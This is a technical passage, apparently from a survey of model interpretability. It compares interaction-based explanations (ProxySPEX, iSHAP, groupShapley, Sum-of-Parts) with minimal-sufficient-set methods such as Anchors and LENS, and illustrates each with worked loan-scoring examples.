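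Gradient-boosted trees are good at finding this kind of structure. Each new tree in the ensemble corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and a tree that splits on one variable can then split on a second and a third. ProxySPEX masks the input at random, records the language model's outputs, and trains the trees to predict those outputs from the masks. The trees then act as a proxy for the language model and take almost no compute to run.

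A tree's Fourier coefficients can be calculated exactly, starting from the leaves. Suppose a tree gives 20 points if debt is low and there is a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. It splits first on whether debt is low and then, if it is, on whether there is a guarantor.

The two leaves at the guarantor split have values 0 and 20. Their average, 10, is the constant, and half their difference (absent minus present), −10, is the guarantor's coefficient. We repeat this at the low-debt split, where the high-debt branch has value 0. Averaging the two branches gives a constant of 5 and a guarantor coefficient of −5. Half their difference gives coefficients of −5 for low debt and 5 for the pair.

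ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients across all the trees and keeps the largest totals. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full list on reviews and captioned images. The method also re-estimates the coefficients it keeps with a regression on the original outputs if that improves the fit.

The experiments covered reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. For d variables, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times d log₂ d masks, which is 768 to 3,072 model calls for 64 sentences and 9,216 to 36,864 for 512 words. The baselines were SPEX and LASSO, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to 0. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than single-variable scores on average. On reviews and captioned images it needed roughly a tenth as many calls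 as SPEX for the same faithfulness, though the saving in time was only threefold to fivefold. (They also applied the method to a network's attention heads.)

The method does less well when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues found this when they tested it on artificial functions made of ten random sets of five variables, with no smaller sets to guide the trees.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which calculates an interaction in one pass through the trees, whereas the work in ProxySPEX can grow exponentially with tree depth. ProxySHAP can also correct for the proxy's errors by estimating the interactions in whatever the trees failed to predict. Across 54 datasets, its estimates of Shapley-style interactions had lower errors than those of ProxySPEX, often by orders of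 magnitude.

Like high-order Möbius coefficients, the correction can be noisy. For interactions of order k among d variables, its variance can grow like d^(k−1) divided by the number of samples, so triples among 100 variables would need many more than 10,000 samples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 variables. ProxySHAP also takes the sets of interest as given, so an analyst who asks for all triples still gets a number for every triple, though a more accurate one.

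### Sparse in which basis?

A model that is sparse in one basis need not be sparse in another. For example, a rule that gives 1 point if all of k conditions hold and 0 otherwise has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, equal to 1, but it has 2^k nonzero Fourier coefficients, all of size 1 / 2^k. With ten conditions, keeping the constant and 200 of the other 1,023 Fourier coefficients gives an R² of only about 0.2, and the prediction for someone who meets all ten conditions is about 0.2 instead of 1.

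The opposite happens with *parity*, which gives 1 point if an odd number of the k conditions hold. Apart from the constant, its only nonzero Fourier coefficient is −½. It has 2^k − 1 nonzero Möbius coefficients, and the coefficient of a set of s variables is (−2)^(s−1). With ten conditions, the coefficient of the full set is −512, even though the rule never gives more than 1 point.

The loan rule has only three terms in the Möbius basis, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients are nonzero. The earlier rule that gives a point for any of ten kinds of collateral has many terms in both bases.

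The choice of basis may also explain part of the hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on. An "and" of five variables has nonzero Fourier coefficients for all its subsets, all of the same size. A model with a few strong "and" terms would therefore look hierarchical in the Fourier basis, even if the smaller sets had no effect of their own.

### Do trained networks encode few interactions?

Quanshi Zhang's research group makes the most ambitious claim about sparsity. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) sets out to prove that sparse interactions usually emerge in well-trained neural networks. It measures interactions with Möbius coefficients, and calls a network's interactions sparse if a few of them closely reproduce the network's behaviour. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports experiments in which most coefficients were close to 0, and suggests treating those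 coefficients as noise.

Not every network has sparse Möbius coefficients. If a network computes parity, for instance, none of its coefficients are small. A proof of sparsity therefore needs conditions that exclude such networks, and it applies to a trained network only if that network meets them.

Calling the small coefficients noise is also risky because there are so many of them. With 20 variables, there are about 1.05 million coefficients, and at 0.0001 points each they would add up to about 105 points, more than our applicant's whole score. A low approximation error for the short list is therefore stronger evidence that the other coefficients can be ignored than a chart in which most bars are close to 0.

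The amount of sparsity also depends on how researchers extract the interactions. Chen and colleagues, from the same group, found that their method of splitting the output into "and" and "or" terms gave sparser interactions than the original Möbius coefficients for the same networks. Sparser interactions make for a shorter explanation, but some of the sparsity comes from the method, so it can't all be treated as a discovery about the network.

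Evidence from other groups is mixed. SPEX found short lists of interactions that predict masked outputs well for film reviews but much less well for DROP, and it searched in a different basis. In the bike-rental example, most subsets had non-zero scores, though many could be small. The random forest with very high-order interactions doesn't contradict the group's claim, because it isn't a neural network, but it suggests that sparsity is not a safe assumption for machine learning in general.

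*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that interactions in large language models are highly sparse in practice. It adds that extracting them exactly still takes a lot of computation, and points to SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical approximations. These methods can show that a short list of interactions works well, but when they fail, it is hard to tell whether the model wasn't sparse or the search missed some interactions.

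### Could a person read the result?

Kang and colleagues note that their explanations use only about 10^−100 percent of the possible coefficients. This percentage is a poor guide to length, since even a list of a billion terms would be a tiny share of the subsets of 1,000 words. A reader cares about the number of terms left, which was between 36 and 370 on average in their experiments and about 200 for ProxySPEX.

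For long inputs, a list of interactions can be shorter than a list with one score per word. SPEX described the longest reviews, which had at least 1,024 words, with 82 terms on average. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, it used 370 terms, far more than the number of words.

Fourier terms are also hard to read. In the loan's Fourier list, low debt and the guarantor each have a coefficient of −8.75, and the pair has 8.75. It is hard to tell from these entries that low debt adds nothing to the score without a guarantor. To work out any applicant's score, a reader would have to add or subtract all eight numbers.

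The analyst can convert the result to Möbius coefficients, which are easier to interpret, but the list may get longer. A single Fourier term for five variables can produce 31 Möbius coefficients, one for each non-empty subset. In the worst case, 200 such terms produce 6,200 coefficients. The conversion adds no new sets if every subset of a listed set is already on the list, so the hierarchy that makes ProxySPEX efficient also limits this growth.

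In the two SPEX papers, Kang and colleagues say that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to understand than single scores. Both papers call for better visualisations, but neither reports testing whether people understand the results. Their examples show only a few of the strongest interactions, which makes the explanation readable but leaves out most of the terms behind the reported R².

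Bin Yu, a co-author of both papers, returned to the issue in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026). The paper proposes standards for judging explanation methods, including that explanations use terms and formats experts already know. Sanchez and Yu find a persistent gap between SPEX's interactions and what they mean to a human reader. They contrast SPEX with a method based on random forests that gives biologists ranked rules about genes and proteins. Those rules are easier to understand, but Sanchez and Yu concede that a very large pool of candidates is still hard for experts to review.

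As with trees, reducing the computation doesn't by itself shorten the list. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* also mentions the option of using units larger than single tokens as the variables. A prompt of 200 words has about 10^60 subsets of words, but if those words form ten sentences, it has only 1,024 subsets of sentences.

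## Can variables be grouped so that fewer scores are needed?

Scoring sentences instead of words gives one score to a whole group of words. An analyst can do the same with any model by putting each variable in exactly one group, which makes a *partition*, and scoring only the groups. A partition of d variables has at most d groups, so the explanation has at most d scores, and it can still show that low debt and a guarantor belong together.

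Choosing the partition is the hard part. Three variables can be partitioned in five ways, 10 in 115,975 ways, and 20 in about 52 trillion. With five or more variables, there are more partitions than subsets.

### How iSHAP chooses the groups

Xu and colleagues designed a method called iSHAP to find a good partition for each prediction. It looks for the one that minimises

( v(all variables) − Σ v(G) )² + λ Σ |G| (|G| − 1) / 2

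where both sums run over the groups G. The first term compares the prediction with what the groups would contribute separately, so it tends to be large if the partition splits up variables that interact. The second term counts the pairs of variables that share a group and charges a penalty of λ for each pair. Without this penalty, a single group containing everything would always be optimal, because its error is 0.

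Once it has a partition, iSHAP treats each group as one player and calculates Shapley values for the groups. Suppose income (A) is on its own, and low debt and the guarantor (B and C) form a group. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes last, so its score is the average, 25. The pair adds 20 points first or 50 last, so it scores 35.

| λ | Best partition | Scores | Squared error in the objective | Largest error in any row of v |
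|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 450 | {A, B, C} | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 450 to 1,600 | {A}, {B, C} | 25, 35 | 900 | 15 |
| above 1,600 | {A}, {B}, {C} | 20, 20, 20 | 2,500 | 30 |

The last column, which isn't part of iSHAP, shows how well the scores predict the whole loan table if a group's score counts only when all its members are present. By that measure, the two-group explanation is the best of the three, although the single group has no error in the objective. The single group's score gives only the combined worth of the three facts, 60 points, which the reader already knew. The objective doesn't reflect this problem because it is based on the sum for one applicant and leaves out the other rows.

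It isn't obvious how to choose λ, which is measured in squared points for the loan. If we rescaled the scores so that 60 points became 1, the thresholds would be 0.125 and about 0.44. Xu and colleagues used 0.005 in their tests on artificial functions, a value that would put all three loan variables in one group.

### Narrowing the search

Finding the best partition is NP-hard, so iSHAP first rules out most candidates with a statistical test on pairs of variables. It runs the model on many inputs in which each variable has a 50% chance of taking its actual value. For each pair, it sorts the outputs by whether both, only one or neither of the variables had their actual values. It then tests whether the joint effect of the two variables differs on average from the sum of their separate effects. It uses the same model runs for every pair.

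If the difference is statistically significant, iSHAP draws a line between the two variables. Two variables can share a group only if a path of these lines connects them. In the loan example, the average difference is 35 points for the pair of low debt and the guarantor, and 15 points for each of the other two pairs, so all three variables are connected and all five partitions remain possible.

The exact version of iSHAP then tries every remaining partition. The greedy version starts with each variable on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger improves the objective most, until no merger helps. It finds the best partition of the loan variables for any λ but fails for the all-or-nothing lender, which gives its 60 points only for all three facts together. Merging any two of that lender's variables doesn't reduce the error, so the greedy search stops immediately. The exact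 search would find the group of three for any λ below 1,200.

The pair test can also miss interactions, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses only averages. Parity of three variables is an extreme case. With all the conditions false in the baseline, each pair has an interaction of −2 if the third condition is false and +2 if it is true. These average to 0, so iSHAP draws no lines between the variables. It gives each variable a third of a point and reports no interaction.

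Even interactions that pass the test may not appear in the groups. Suppose low debt and a guarantor together add 30 points, two other facts together subtract 30, and none of the four has any effect alone. The separate contributions add up to 0, which is also the prediction, so the grouping that best meets the objective keeps all four variables apart.

With many variables, the opposite risk is connecting pairs that don't interact. Xu and colleagues used a significance level of 1% on the artificial functions. With 100 variables and no real interactions, we would expect this to connect about 50 of the 4,950 pairs by chance. Only the objective can then keep the variables in those pairs in separate groups.

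In their experiments, though, removing the test made the exact search much slower, and it made both versions less accurate because they fitted interactions that weren't there.

### Bike rentals, credit and Covid-19

For the bike-rental prediction that NSHAP explained with 751 non-zero scores, iSHAP found two groups of interacting variables. One contains the season, humidity and temperature, and describes a dry and fairly warm day for winter. The other describes a Saturday with little wind. These groups are much easier to understand than NSHAP's list, in which temperature has a score of −702 alone and +259 combined with the season. SHAP's list is also short, but its scores attribute higher demand to winter and lower demand to the mild temperature.

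Xu and colleagues also tested whether iSHAP recovers known groups. They generated functions of 4 to 100 variables by adding up products or sine functions, each on a separate group of variables. For up to ten variables, iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than NSHAP. With more variables, NSHAP exceeded its limit of ten minutes per explanation. The greedy version of iSHAP did almost as well as the exact one. But every function in this test was a sum over groups that didn't overlap, which is the structure a partition can describe.

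In a more informative test, on seven real datasets, the researchers built a new case from two existing ones by picking each value at random from one or the other. They then predicted the model's output for the new case by adding up the scores for those values, taken from the explanations of the two original cases. iSHAP was the most accurate on all seven datasets. On the credit data, it reached an R² of 0.9, while SHAP, NSHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input) reached 0.6 to 0.7.

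The researchers redrew any mixture that split one of iSHAP's groups between the two cases. In the loan example, that would exclude everyone with low debt but no guarantor, or the reverse. This doesn't necessarily favour iSHAP, since SHAP's largest errors for the loan are among the excluded applicants. But the high R² doesn't cover mixtures in which only one member of a group changes.

NSHAP could handle at most 16 variables. The exact version of iSHAP could explain up to 32 within an hour, and the greedy version could explain hundreds.

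The paper's case study used a random forest trained on data from 1,540 patients hospitalised with Covid-19. The model correctly predicted that a 55-year-old with hypertension and diabetes would survive. SHAP gave age +28.1 percentage points, hypertension +7.1 and diabetes −3.6, so it counted hypertension in favour of survival, although hypertension is a known risk factor. NSHAP took 30 minutes and produced 2,516 values. The paper's tables show only nine variables, which have 511 non-empty subsets, so the model presumably used more. Greedy iSHAP took less than a second and divided the nine variables into six groups. Age, hypertension and diabetes formed one group, worth 28.8 points, of which iSHAP attributed 18.6 to interaction.

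Xu and colleagues attribute this to age. They say hypertension and diabetes generally reduce the chance of survival, but less so for someone younger than most patients in the dataset. That is plausible, but it goes beyond what the explanation contains. Three variables can interact in three pairs and one triple, and the figure of 18.6 doesn't distinguish between them. The lines from the pair test narrow this down a little but make the explanation longer.

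The 2024 version of the paper reports no user study. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Xu and colleagues say a user study suggests that people perceive iSHAP as more interpretable and trustworthy. As with short rules, that doesn't show that people understand the model or make better decisions.

### Splitting only where nothing interacts

In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) take a stricter approach that needs no λ. They group variables that interact, directly or through other variables. If the model is exactly a sum of separate parts, each part has its own group. The groups don't affect each other, so each one's Shapley value is v(G), the output when only that group is present.

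The method tests whether a variable interacts with a whole set of other variables at once and divides the set further only if it finds an interaction. Its running time grows as d log d for d variables, so it is far faster than checking every partition. On artificial functions with known groups, it recovered the groups and their values without error.

Grouping the variables doesn't usefully shorten the explanation of the loan, because all three interact and end up in one group worth 60 points. Variables can also end up in a single group when each interacts only with the next, since the chain connects them all. In a large neural network, most variables probably interact at least slightly, so the groups will depend on how strong an interaction must be for the test to count it.

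With conditional averaging, correlation in the data also puts variables in the same group. Sivill and Flach consider this an advantage, because a variable that the model ignores no longer gets a separate score just for being correlated with one it uses. They also suggest comparing the groups from marginal and conditional averaging to see whether an interaction comes from the model or from the data.

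### Groups chosen by the analyst

Analysts can also choose the groups before looking at the model. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proposes grouping variables either by type or by how strongly they depend on each other, then calculating Shapley values with the groups as players, as iSHAP does. With 50 variables in five groups, the sum for each score has 16 terms instead of about 560 trillion. The software described in *shapr* (2025) lets analysts do this by supplying a list of groups.

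Grouping works well when several variables record the same thing. In the earlier example with two identical debt reports, putting both in one group restores debt's score to 20, the same as the scores for income and the guarantor. Jullum and colleagues suggest similarly grouping the many yes-or-no variables that analysts often create from a category, such as job type, before giving it to a model.

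Larger groups can hide the individual variables that the reader most wants to know about. Jullum and colleagues trained a random forest on 10,302 car insurance records to predict whether a customer would make a claim. They sorted its 23 variables into personal information, track record and car information. One customer was a single mother of four who drove 27 miles to work and had two children who also drove. Personal information raised her predicted risk more than the other two groups. Jullum and colleagues attributed this to her commute and the young drivers.

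But personal information covers 13 variables, including gender, income, marital status and whether the customer is a single parent. The same group score could mean that the model penalises her for being a single mother. A customer who suspects discrimination, or a regulator checking for it, needs to know which of these variables the model used, and the group score doesn't show that.

Grouping can also change the scores of variables outside the group. Income scores 20 for the loan if every variable is on its own, but 25 if the other two form a group, because the 30-point interaction is then split between two players instead of three. In general, group scores divide each Möbius coefficient equally among the groups that contain any of its variables, instead of among the variables themselves.

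The effect can be much larger. The earlier lender gives 60 points only for meeting all 20 conditions, so each condition scores 3. If we group 19 of the conditions and leave one on its own, that one scores 30. An analyst could therefore make any condition look ten times as important, or hide it inside a large group, without changing the model.

A group's score equals the sum of its variables' individual scores if the model adds up separate functions of the groups and the groups are statistically independent. Jullum and colleagues say that these conditions rarely hold in practice. In their simulations, correlation between groups often made the two calculations give different results. They also say that there is no gold standard for choosing groups, and that it may help to explain the same prediction with several groupings. This would make the analyst's influence easier to see, but would also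 give the reader more to read.

The *Owen value* keeps a score for every variable. As Sivill and Flach describe it, the method uses Shapley values to divide the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members in the same way. With low debt and the guarantor in one group, income scores 25 and the other two score 17.5 each. This shows what happens inside the group, but there are as many scores as in SHAP, and they still depend on who chose the groups.

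### When interactions overlap

Partitions cannot describe some simple lenders. Suppose a lender gives 30 points for steady income with low debt and another 30 for steady income with a guarantor. The Möbius list has just these two entries. But a partition can put income in only one group, so it must either separate one of the pairs or put all three variables together. With income and low debt in one group and the guarantor alone, the scores are 45 and 15, which do not show the link between the guarantor and income. Xu and colleagues say they plan to let a variable take part in several interactions, which would mean giving up the partition.

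*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) allows overlapping groups and gives a mathematical argument that scores for single variables aren't enough. For every set of variables that could be removed from an input, it compares the resulting drop in the output with the sum of the removed variables' scores. The total *deletion error* is the sum of these gaps. The total *insertion error* is calculated similarly, but by adding variables to an empty input.

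Suppose a rule gives 1 point if all d conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Removing any one condition loses the whole point, and removing more changes nothing further. Scores that add up can't reproduce this. You et al. prove a lower bound on the total deletion error for such rules. They also conjecture that the bound grows exponentially, based on a curve fitted to results for 2 to 20 variables. *Sum-of-Parts Models*, an earlier version of the paper, had presented this growth as a theorem for up to 20 variables.

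For this rule, the conjecture isn't needed, because we can calculate the minimum directly. The conditions are interchangeable, so equal scores are as good as any. For even d, the best choice is 2/d each, and the smallest possible total error is

C(d, d/2) − 1

where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the conditions. With 20 conditions, that comes to 184,755, so the growth is indeed exponential.

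But the total is large mainly because it covers more than a million sets. The average error per non-empty set falls from 0.33 with two conditions to 0.18 with 20. The average isn't a good guide either, because most sets contain roughly half the conditions, and these scores work well for sets of that size. Someone who loses a single condition would expect from the scores to lose 0.1 points but would actually lose 1.

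The size of the error also depends on which kind we measure. If we give every condition a score of 0, the total insertion error for the same rule is only 1, because the scores are wrong only when all the conditions are present. You et al. therefore use a sum of two overlapping "and" rules for their result on insertion. Their fitted curve gives a minimum total error of about 139 for 18 variables. This averages about 0.0005 over the 262,144 sets, which is small because the output is 0 for nearly all of them.

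They also prove that scores for groups can have no error. If a model is a polynomial with m terms, m groups are enough, each containing exactly the variables in one term. For yes-or-no variables, these groups are the Möbius list again, which has three groups in the loan example. The theorem doesn't guarantee that m is small, since a polynomial in 20 yes-or-no variables can have more than a million terms.

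The Sum-of-Parts framework (You et al.) keeps the number of scores small by changing the model. It adds two trained components to an existing network. The first selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the input's variables (patches of an image, for example). The original network makes a separate prediction from each group, and the second component gives each prediction a weight, which is often 0. The final output is exactly the weighted sum of these predictions.

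This makes the model less accurate. The error rate rose from 9.7% for the original network to 26.7% on a set of ImageNet photographs, and from 31.8% to 36.6% on a reading-comprehension dataset. Sum-of-Parts still had the lowest error among the self-explaining models in the image comparison, and five groups worked about as well as 20, so the explanation can be quite short.

The exact sum also leaves part of the process unexplained. The component that selects the groups sees the whole image, so it could recognise the object and encode the answer in its choice of patches. You et al. checked for this by training another network to guess the label from the shapes of the groups alone, and it did no better than chance. But the original network also combines the patches within each group in ways that the explanation doesn't show. If a group contains a dog's head and the grass behind it, the reader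 can't tell whether the network would have recognised the dog without the grass.

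## Can an explanation name one small set of variables instead of scoring them all?

An explanation made of group scores still includes every variable. If the reader only wants to know why the model made a decision, an explanation can instead name just a few variables whose values are enough to determine it. For example, "low debt and a guarantor" is enough to explain a loan approval at 20 points.

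As in the example of the silent alarm, a set of variables is *sufficient* if its values fix the decision whatever the other variables are, and *minimal* if dropping any member would make it insufficient. It is *smallest* if no sufficient set has fewer members. A smallest set is always minimal, but a minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. (Much of the literature calls minimal sufficient sets "abductive explanations".)

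For the applicant with steady income (A), low debt (B) and a guarantor (C), the sets depend on the cut-off.

| Points needed for approval | Minimal sufficient sets | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | {A} and {B, C} | {A} |
| 20 | {B, C} | {B, C} |
| 50 | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} |

These sets explain why our applicant was approved, but not why the score was 60. At a cut-off of 20, an applicant who only just passes with low debt and a guarantor gets the same explanation as ours, who has 40 points to spare. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) defend explaining decisions instead of scores in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, arguing that a loan applicant probably cares less about why her credit score has its exact value than about why it is below some threshold, such as 700. That seems right for someone the lender has refused, but someone who wants to know how safely she passed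 still needs the score.

Even for a refusal, a sufficient set may not tell the applicant everything she needs to change. The earlier applicant paid off her debt and still scored 10. "High debt" and "no guarantor" were each sufficient for her first refusal, so she needed to change both.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, therefore distinguish sufficient sets from *contrastive* sets, which are minimal sets of variables whose values could change the decision if they were different. For her first refusal, the only contrastive set is debt and guarantor together. If we pick at least one variable from every contrastive set, and none that we could drop, we get a minimal sufficient set. Picking from every minimal sufficient set in the same way gives a contrastive set. At a cut-off of 10, for example, our original applicant's contrastive sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, so her minimal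 sufficient sets are {A} and {B, C}. Because this method needs the whole list of sets, an applicant can't work out what to change from one sufficient set alone.

### Dropping variables one at a time

A simple algorithm finds a minimal set. It starts with all the variables and goes through them in any order, dropping each one if the set is still sufficient without it. One pass is enough because adding variables to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so if we couldn't drop a variable from a larger set, we can't drop it from a smaller one.

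With 20 variables, this takes 20 checks, but the result depends on the order in which we try to drop them. At a cut-off of 10, if we try income first, we drop it and keep low debt and the guarantor. If we try income last, we have already dropped the other two, so we keep only income.

The explanation an algorithm finds can be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady income or meets all 19 of its other conditions. If an applicant meets all 20 and the algorithm tries removing income first, it returns the other 19 conditions as the explanation, although income alone would be enough.

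Finding a smallest set is harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared three types of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. One of them, the *perceptron*, adds up weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold.

| Task | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
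| Decide whether any sufficient set has at most k variables | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

None of the entries ending in "complete" has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Computer scientists strongly believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder than NP-complete ones, so the smallest set for a neural network is infeasible to find in the worst case, even if each check were quick.

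A small set is easy to find for a perceptron because we can rank its variables. For an approved applicant, we calculate how far the total would fall if each variable took its other value. We then add variables to the set, starting with the largest fall, until the total stays above the threshold even when all the remaining variables take their worst values. No similar ranking works for a tree, because the importance of one variable can depend on the others.

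The order is reversed for Shapley values. When the variables are independent, these are easy to compute for trees but hard for logistic regression, which makes decisions the same way as a perceptron. Barceló and colleagues, who also measure interpretability by how hard the computation is, conclude that trees and perceptrons are both more interpretable than neural networks, but that which of the two is more interpretable depends on the question.

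In a decision tree, the tests on the path to a leaf guarantee the decision, so they give an explanation without the algorithm, but many of those tests can be redundant. If a tree for the 20-point lender tests income first, every path includes income, even though it makes no difference to any decision.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a decision tree for noughts and crosses in which one path tests five squares. They tried all eight combinations of values for three of the squares and found that the other two were enough to determine the tree's prediction. In the worst case, a path tests every variable in the model when one would be enough. An algorithm can remove the redundant variables from a tree's path in polynomial time. For a decision list, an ordered series of if-then rules, finding even one minimal set is hard in theory, although existing programs do it efficiently in practice.

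### Proofs for neural networks

For a neural network, each check requires a proof that no combination of values for the other variables changes the decision. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 variables, so the simple algorithm needs 784 of these proofs, one after another.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tries to make this faster by working with a reduced version of the network. Any set sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original, but it may include variables that the original doesn't need. The algorithm therefore refines the reduced network step by step, and the explanation gets smaller until it is provably minimal for the original.

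*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to choose an order for the variables. The method calculates guaranteed bounds on the network's output and uses them to discard irrelevant variables. The remaining set may not be minimal, so the paper also estimates how far it could be from a minimal set in the worst case. It reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VERIX+, an earlier method, on medium-sized and large networks, and describes FAME as the first method to handle large networks while also making the explanations smaller.

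If a model has no small sufficient set, even a minimal set will be large, and more computing can't shrink it. For example, if a decision depends on whether an odd number of ten conditions hold, changing any one condition reverses the decision, so the only sufficient set contains all ten. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that a minimal set may be too large for a person to grasp.

### How many minimal sets can there be?

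A minimal set can't contain another minimal set, because the larger one would include unnecessary variables. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that, for an even number of variables d, there can be at most C(d, d/2) sets if none contains another. The limit is therefore 252 minimal sets for ten variables and 184,756 for 20.

Some ordinary rules reach this limit. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least ten of its 20 conditions. For an applicant who meets all 20, each of the 184,756 possible sets of ten conditions is minimal and sufficient.

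The lender could correctly give her any one of these sets as the explanation, and no shorter set would guarantee her approval. But she might well think that only those ten conditions mattered, when all 20 count equally. The lender's rule is shorter and more informative than the explanation, but a sufficient set can only list specific conditions, so it can't express "any ten". Shapley values would at least give all 20 conditions the same score.

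Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* that many methods return only one set even when there are several. They use made-up models of reviews and a looser definition of sufficiency, under which a set of words is sufficient if the model gives almost the same output when the other words are blanked out or deleted. For example, one model scores the taste of a beer and gives the review "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6. The words "tastes" and "good" are sufficient for that score, and so are "tastes" and "refreshing". A method called SIS returns several sets, but they can't share words, so it would find only one of these two.

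The looser definition is much easier to check, since it takes one run of the model, but it can leave out variables that the strict definition would include. Another of their models adds up the scores for each aspect of a beer. Suppose a review calls the appearance "amazing", the smell "good" and the taste "bad". The smell and the taste cancel out, so "amazing" and "appearance" form a minimal set. The strict definition would also require smell and taste, because a review that rated the taste lower would get a different score.

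Camburu and colleagues think neither minimal sets nor Shapley values are always better. In one example, a model gives 0.9 to reviews containing "very good", 0.7 to other reviews containing "nice", and 0.6 to any remaining reviews containing "good". For a review that contains both "nice" and "very good", the minimal set is "very" and "good". But the Shapley value of "nice" is about three times that of "very" (0.37 against 0.12), because "nice" alone is enough for a score of 0.7. Both explanations are correct, and Camburu and colleagues suggest that showing them together might help, though they hadn't tested this with users.

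### Settling for a high probability

Strict sufficiency requires the decision to stay the same for every combination of the other variables' values, including combinations that almost never occur. Requiring only that the decision stay the same with high probability, for example 90%, usually allows smaller sets.

*Anchors*, a method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, is an early example. As Watson and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a list of conditions that the input meets. It keeps those conditions fixed, varies everything else at random and measures how often the model gives the same decision. This share, the *precision*, has to reach a threshold τ. Among the lists that pass, Anchors tries to find the one with the greatest *coverage*, meaning the one that applies to the most cases. This favours short lists, because each extra condition excludes some cases.

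Suppose that 95% of the lender's applicants have a guarantor, whatever their debt, and half have low debt. At a cut-off of 20 points and a threshold of 0.9, "low debt" is now enough, because 95% of applicants with low debt get the loan. The explanation leaves out the guarantor for much the same reason that people don't mention oxygen when they explain the *Challenger* disaster. That suits most applicants, but it misleads the 5% without a guarantor, who might pay off their debts in the hope of a loan.

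The simple algorithm for finding minimal sets can also fail here, because adding a variable can lower the probability. Suppose a lender requires low debt and either a guarantor or a steady income, and each is true of half the applicants, independently of the others. We want to explain why someone with low debt, a guarantor and no steady income was approved, using a probability threshold of 0.7.

- "Low debt" passes, with a probability of 0.75.
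- "Low debt, no steady income" fails, with 0.5.
- "Low debt, guarantor" passes, with 1.

If the algorithm tries to drop the guarantor first, it can't, because that leaves the set with 0.5. It then drops income, can't drop low debt, and stops at "low debt, guarantor", missing the shorter set.

### How LENS lists the sets

Watson and colleagues' method, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), avoids this problem by examining the sets in order, starting with those the user would most like to see. These are usually the smallest, but the user can also rank them by the cost of changing the variables. The method uses two probabilities. For a factor c, such as "has low debt and a guarantor", and a decision y,

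PS(c, y) = P(decision is y | c holds)

PN(c, y) = P(c holds | decision is y)

PS is the *probability of sufficiency* and corresponds to precision in Anchors. PN is the *probability of necessity*, the share of cases with this decision that the factor covers. Both depend on the distribution of cases, which the analyst has to choose, like the removal convention for v(S). Watson and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no decision, the value function behind Shapley values is a probability of sufficiency. Shapley values average the changes in this probability over all sets, while LENS picks out particular sets for which it is high.

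A factor is *τ-minimal* if its probability of sufficiency is at least τ and no factor preferred to it also reaches that threshold. LENS returns all τ-minimal factors, along with a combined probability of necessity for the whole list.

That last number measures how much an explanation with only one set leaves out. Suppose all eight combinations in the loan table are equally common and the cut-off is 10, so five lead to approval. Steady income covers four of the five (80%), and low debt with a guarantor covers two (40%). Together they cover all five. For the lender that requires any ten of 20 conditions, a single set of ten covers only about one in 600 of the approved combinations.

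Lowering τ makes the sets smaller but can hide how the variables combine. At τ = 1, LENS would list "steady income" and "low debt and a guarantor" for the 10-point lender. At τ = 0.7, it would list "steady income", "low debt" and "a guarantor" separately, since each of the last two comes with approval 75% of the time. The reader would no longer learn that an applicant without steady income needs both low debt and a guarantor to be approved.

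Watson and colleagues prove that, given the exact probabilities, LENS is sound and complete, meaning it returns every τ-minimal factor and nothing else. The proof is short because LENS searches the whole space of candidate factors. This search guarantees completeness but can take exponential computation, since d variables can produce 2^d sets. If the probabilities are estimated from a sample, LENS can make mistakes, but Watson and colleagues prove that no other method with the same false positive rate finds more of the true factors.

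In a test on 100 cases from a German credit dataset, with the threshold τ set to 0.9, the sets from Anchors fell short in 14% of cases and those from LENS never did. The 14% is less of a failure than it sounds, because by default Anchors is designed to meet the threshold with only 90% confidence.

In another test, both methods explained why a model classified the shortened film review "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Anchors named six of the seven words, while LENS found that "choose" or "even" alone was enough for the negative classification. Part of the difference arises because LENS replaced the words it removed with a fixed placeholder, whereas Anchors varied them at random.

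### "A feature, not a bug"

Watson and colleagues acknowledge that listing every subset is often impractical, but they consider this "a feature, not a bug". They argue that explanations with many factors are hard to understand as well as to compute, citing Tim Miller's review and the limits of short-term memory. They doubt that a list of all the τ-minimal factors for a very large number of variables would help anyone, even if a computer could find them.

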